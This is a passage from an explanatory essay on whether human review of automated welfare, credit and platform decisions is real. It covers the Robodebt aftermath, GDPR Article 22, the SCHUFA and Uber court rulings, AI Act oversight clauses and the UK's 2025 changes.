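Australia's government also used public money to refund the Robodebt debts. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the anti-corruption body first declined to investigate because it expected little new evidence. SBS also reports that the anti-corruption body's inspector then found that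 its head had ties to one of the six and had not adequately withdrawn from the decision, which was overturned.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission eventually found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: the Human Services manager who misled Social Services, and the deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Inquiries often face this trade-off, because rules that stop prosecutors from using what witnesses tell an inquiry help it learn what happened but make convictions harder.

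For years, claimants took the blame in both welfare scandals, while the caseworkers nearest to the decisions took little of it. Elish suggests that blame can also fall on people outside a system, such as drivers who ran into the back of Google's unusually cautious test cars. A parent whom the Dutch tax authority labelled a fraudster had even less control than those drivers. Applying Elish's concept to claimants stretches it, since it mainly concerns operators, but it describes the years before the courts and inquiries blamed the state.

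Timing may explain part of the difference between these cases. Police and prosecutors formed a view of the Uber crash before the full investigation ended, while the welfare inquiries had years of documents. But a camera had also recorded the Uber operator breaking a clear rule, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

Data protection law deals with the earlier question of whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person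 can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The organisation must also give them meaningful information about the system's logic.

An organisation avoids these duties if it can show that a person made the decision, which is why Green thinks the word "solely" encourages token signatures. EU regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, and a review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a system's output without real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

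This test directly covers two of the six conditions for effective oversight, information and the freedom to decide otherwise. It sets no minimum time for a review, but time matters indirectly because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds.

### The credit score behind a loan refusal

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and explained broadly how it worked, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

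If the Court had accepted this argument, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The lender would have had to explain a score without knowing how it worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The decisive fact was the referring German court's finding that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

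A follow-up judgment in February 2025 concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The SCHUFA judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose two lenders each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. One reads every applicant's payslips and finds five who can clearly afford the loan. The other approves five existing customers and refuses the rest without reading their applications. Only the first lender reviews anything, but the score would seem equally decisive to a judge who looked only at refusal rates, so a careful lender would do well to keep records of what its staff checked.

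The judgment could matter a good deal for welfare scores, but a claimant would have to show that selection for investigation is a decision with significant effects. Försäkringskassan said that selection is not a disadvantage, and the Swedish regulator closed its case without settling the point. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025).

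### The Uber drivers who lost their accounts

The best-known ruling on whether a human review was real came in a case against Uber. The company had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said that a specialist team investigated these signs and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021.

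The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before the decisions. The court ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors had led to the decisions and rejected its claim that trade secrets justified withholding them. Later that year a lower court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

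Uber lost because it could not prove that its human review was real, so the ruling is useful well beyond ride-hailing. An organisation that relies on a human review has to be able to show who did it, what they knew and what they did. Michigan's records of "some staff involvement" in fraud findings would probably have failed that test. But the order only gave the drivers an explanation, and a driver who wanted the account back would still have had to challenge the deactivation.

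### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems. The Article 14 duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

| Clause | What the provider must do | Condition of oversight |
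|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use | All six, in general terms |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | None directly |
| 14(3) | Build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to adopt, in proportion to the risk | Depends on the measures |
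| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits and to notice anomalies | Information, attention |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Attention |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly | Information |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system | Freedom to decide otherwise |
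| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to stop the system safely | Freedom to decide otherwise |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, ensure that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Information, freedom and some independence |

Paragraph 4 only requires that the system "enable" oversight. A provider can supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and the deployer can then give each reviewer 11 seconds a file. The two-person rule in paragraph 5 is stricter because it requires an actual check. But the reviewers have to be independent only of each other, not of their employer, and EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the rule as disproportionate.

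Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This partly makes up for the lack of a rule on inputs in Article 14, but it does not entitle the reviewer to see them. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is long enough to check how quickly reviewers work if the logs record review times.

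The provider and the deployer therefore share the duty to leave staff free to decide otherwise, since the provider supplies the override and the deployer must grant the authority to use it. The Act does not say how a deployer should treat staff who often use the override. A manager like those in the Polish employment service could grant the authority in writing but discourage its use in practice. A regulator would then have to argue that the authority was not real.

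The Act never mentions time for review. "Necessary support" could reasonably include it, but a deployer that wanted fast reviews would read the phrase as excluding it. The Act also doesn't require the provider or the deployer to test whether overseers notice errors, or to make overseers independent of the managers who benefit from quick approvals.

Under the Act, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer has no duty to act on what its own reviewers report, although EU whistleblower law will protect people who report breaches of the Act. Under these rules, an employee like Sandra Palmen would have more protection but still no power to make her superiors follow her advice.

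Article 86 may help affected people more than any of the oversight clauses. It entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision based on its output. This applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so a deployer cannot avoid the duty by having a person sign off.

### Later dates, missing standards and the UK's wording

An amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring and public benefits from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July. Systems on the market before the rules apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by a final deadline.

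The delay was partly to allow time for technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers human oversight, and providers that follow an officially recognised standard will be presumed to comply. The standard could therefore do much to settle what "effectively overseen" means. If it requires providers to measure how many errors overseers catch, Article 14 will be demanding. If it only requires them to document an override function, a system that nobody ever overrides could comply. The EDPS checklist, which recommends a maximum workload for each shift, is only advisory.

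In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a way that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

The UK has changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act thus puts the regulators' objection to token gestures into law, and a lender that copied a credit score would find it hard to claim meaningful involvement.

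But the same Act lets organisations make many more decisions automatically. Decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, no longer need to fit one of the old exceptions. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. This may be reasonable where the alternative was someone signing a file they hadn't read, as long as people learn of the decision in time and the person who hears the challenge can change it.

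The Act also lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could rule out a review by someone who has not opened the file, or declare that a brief check is enough.
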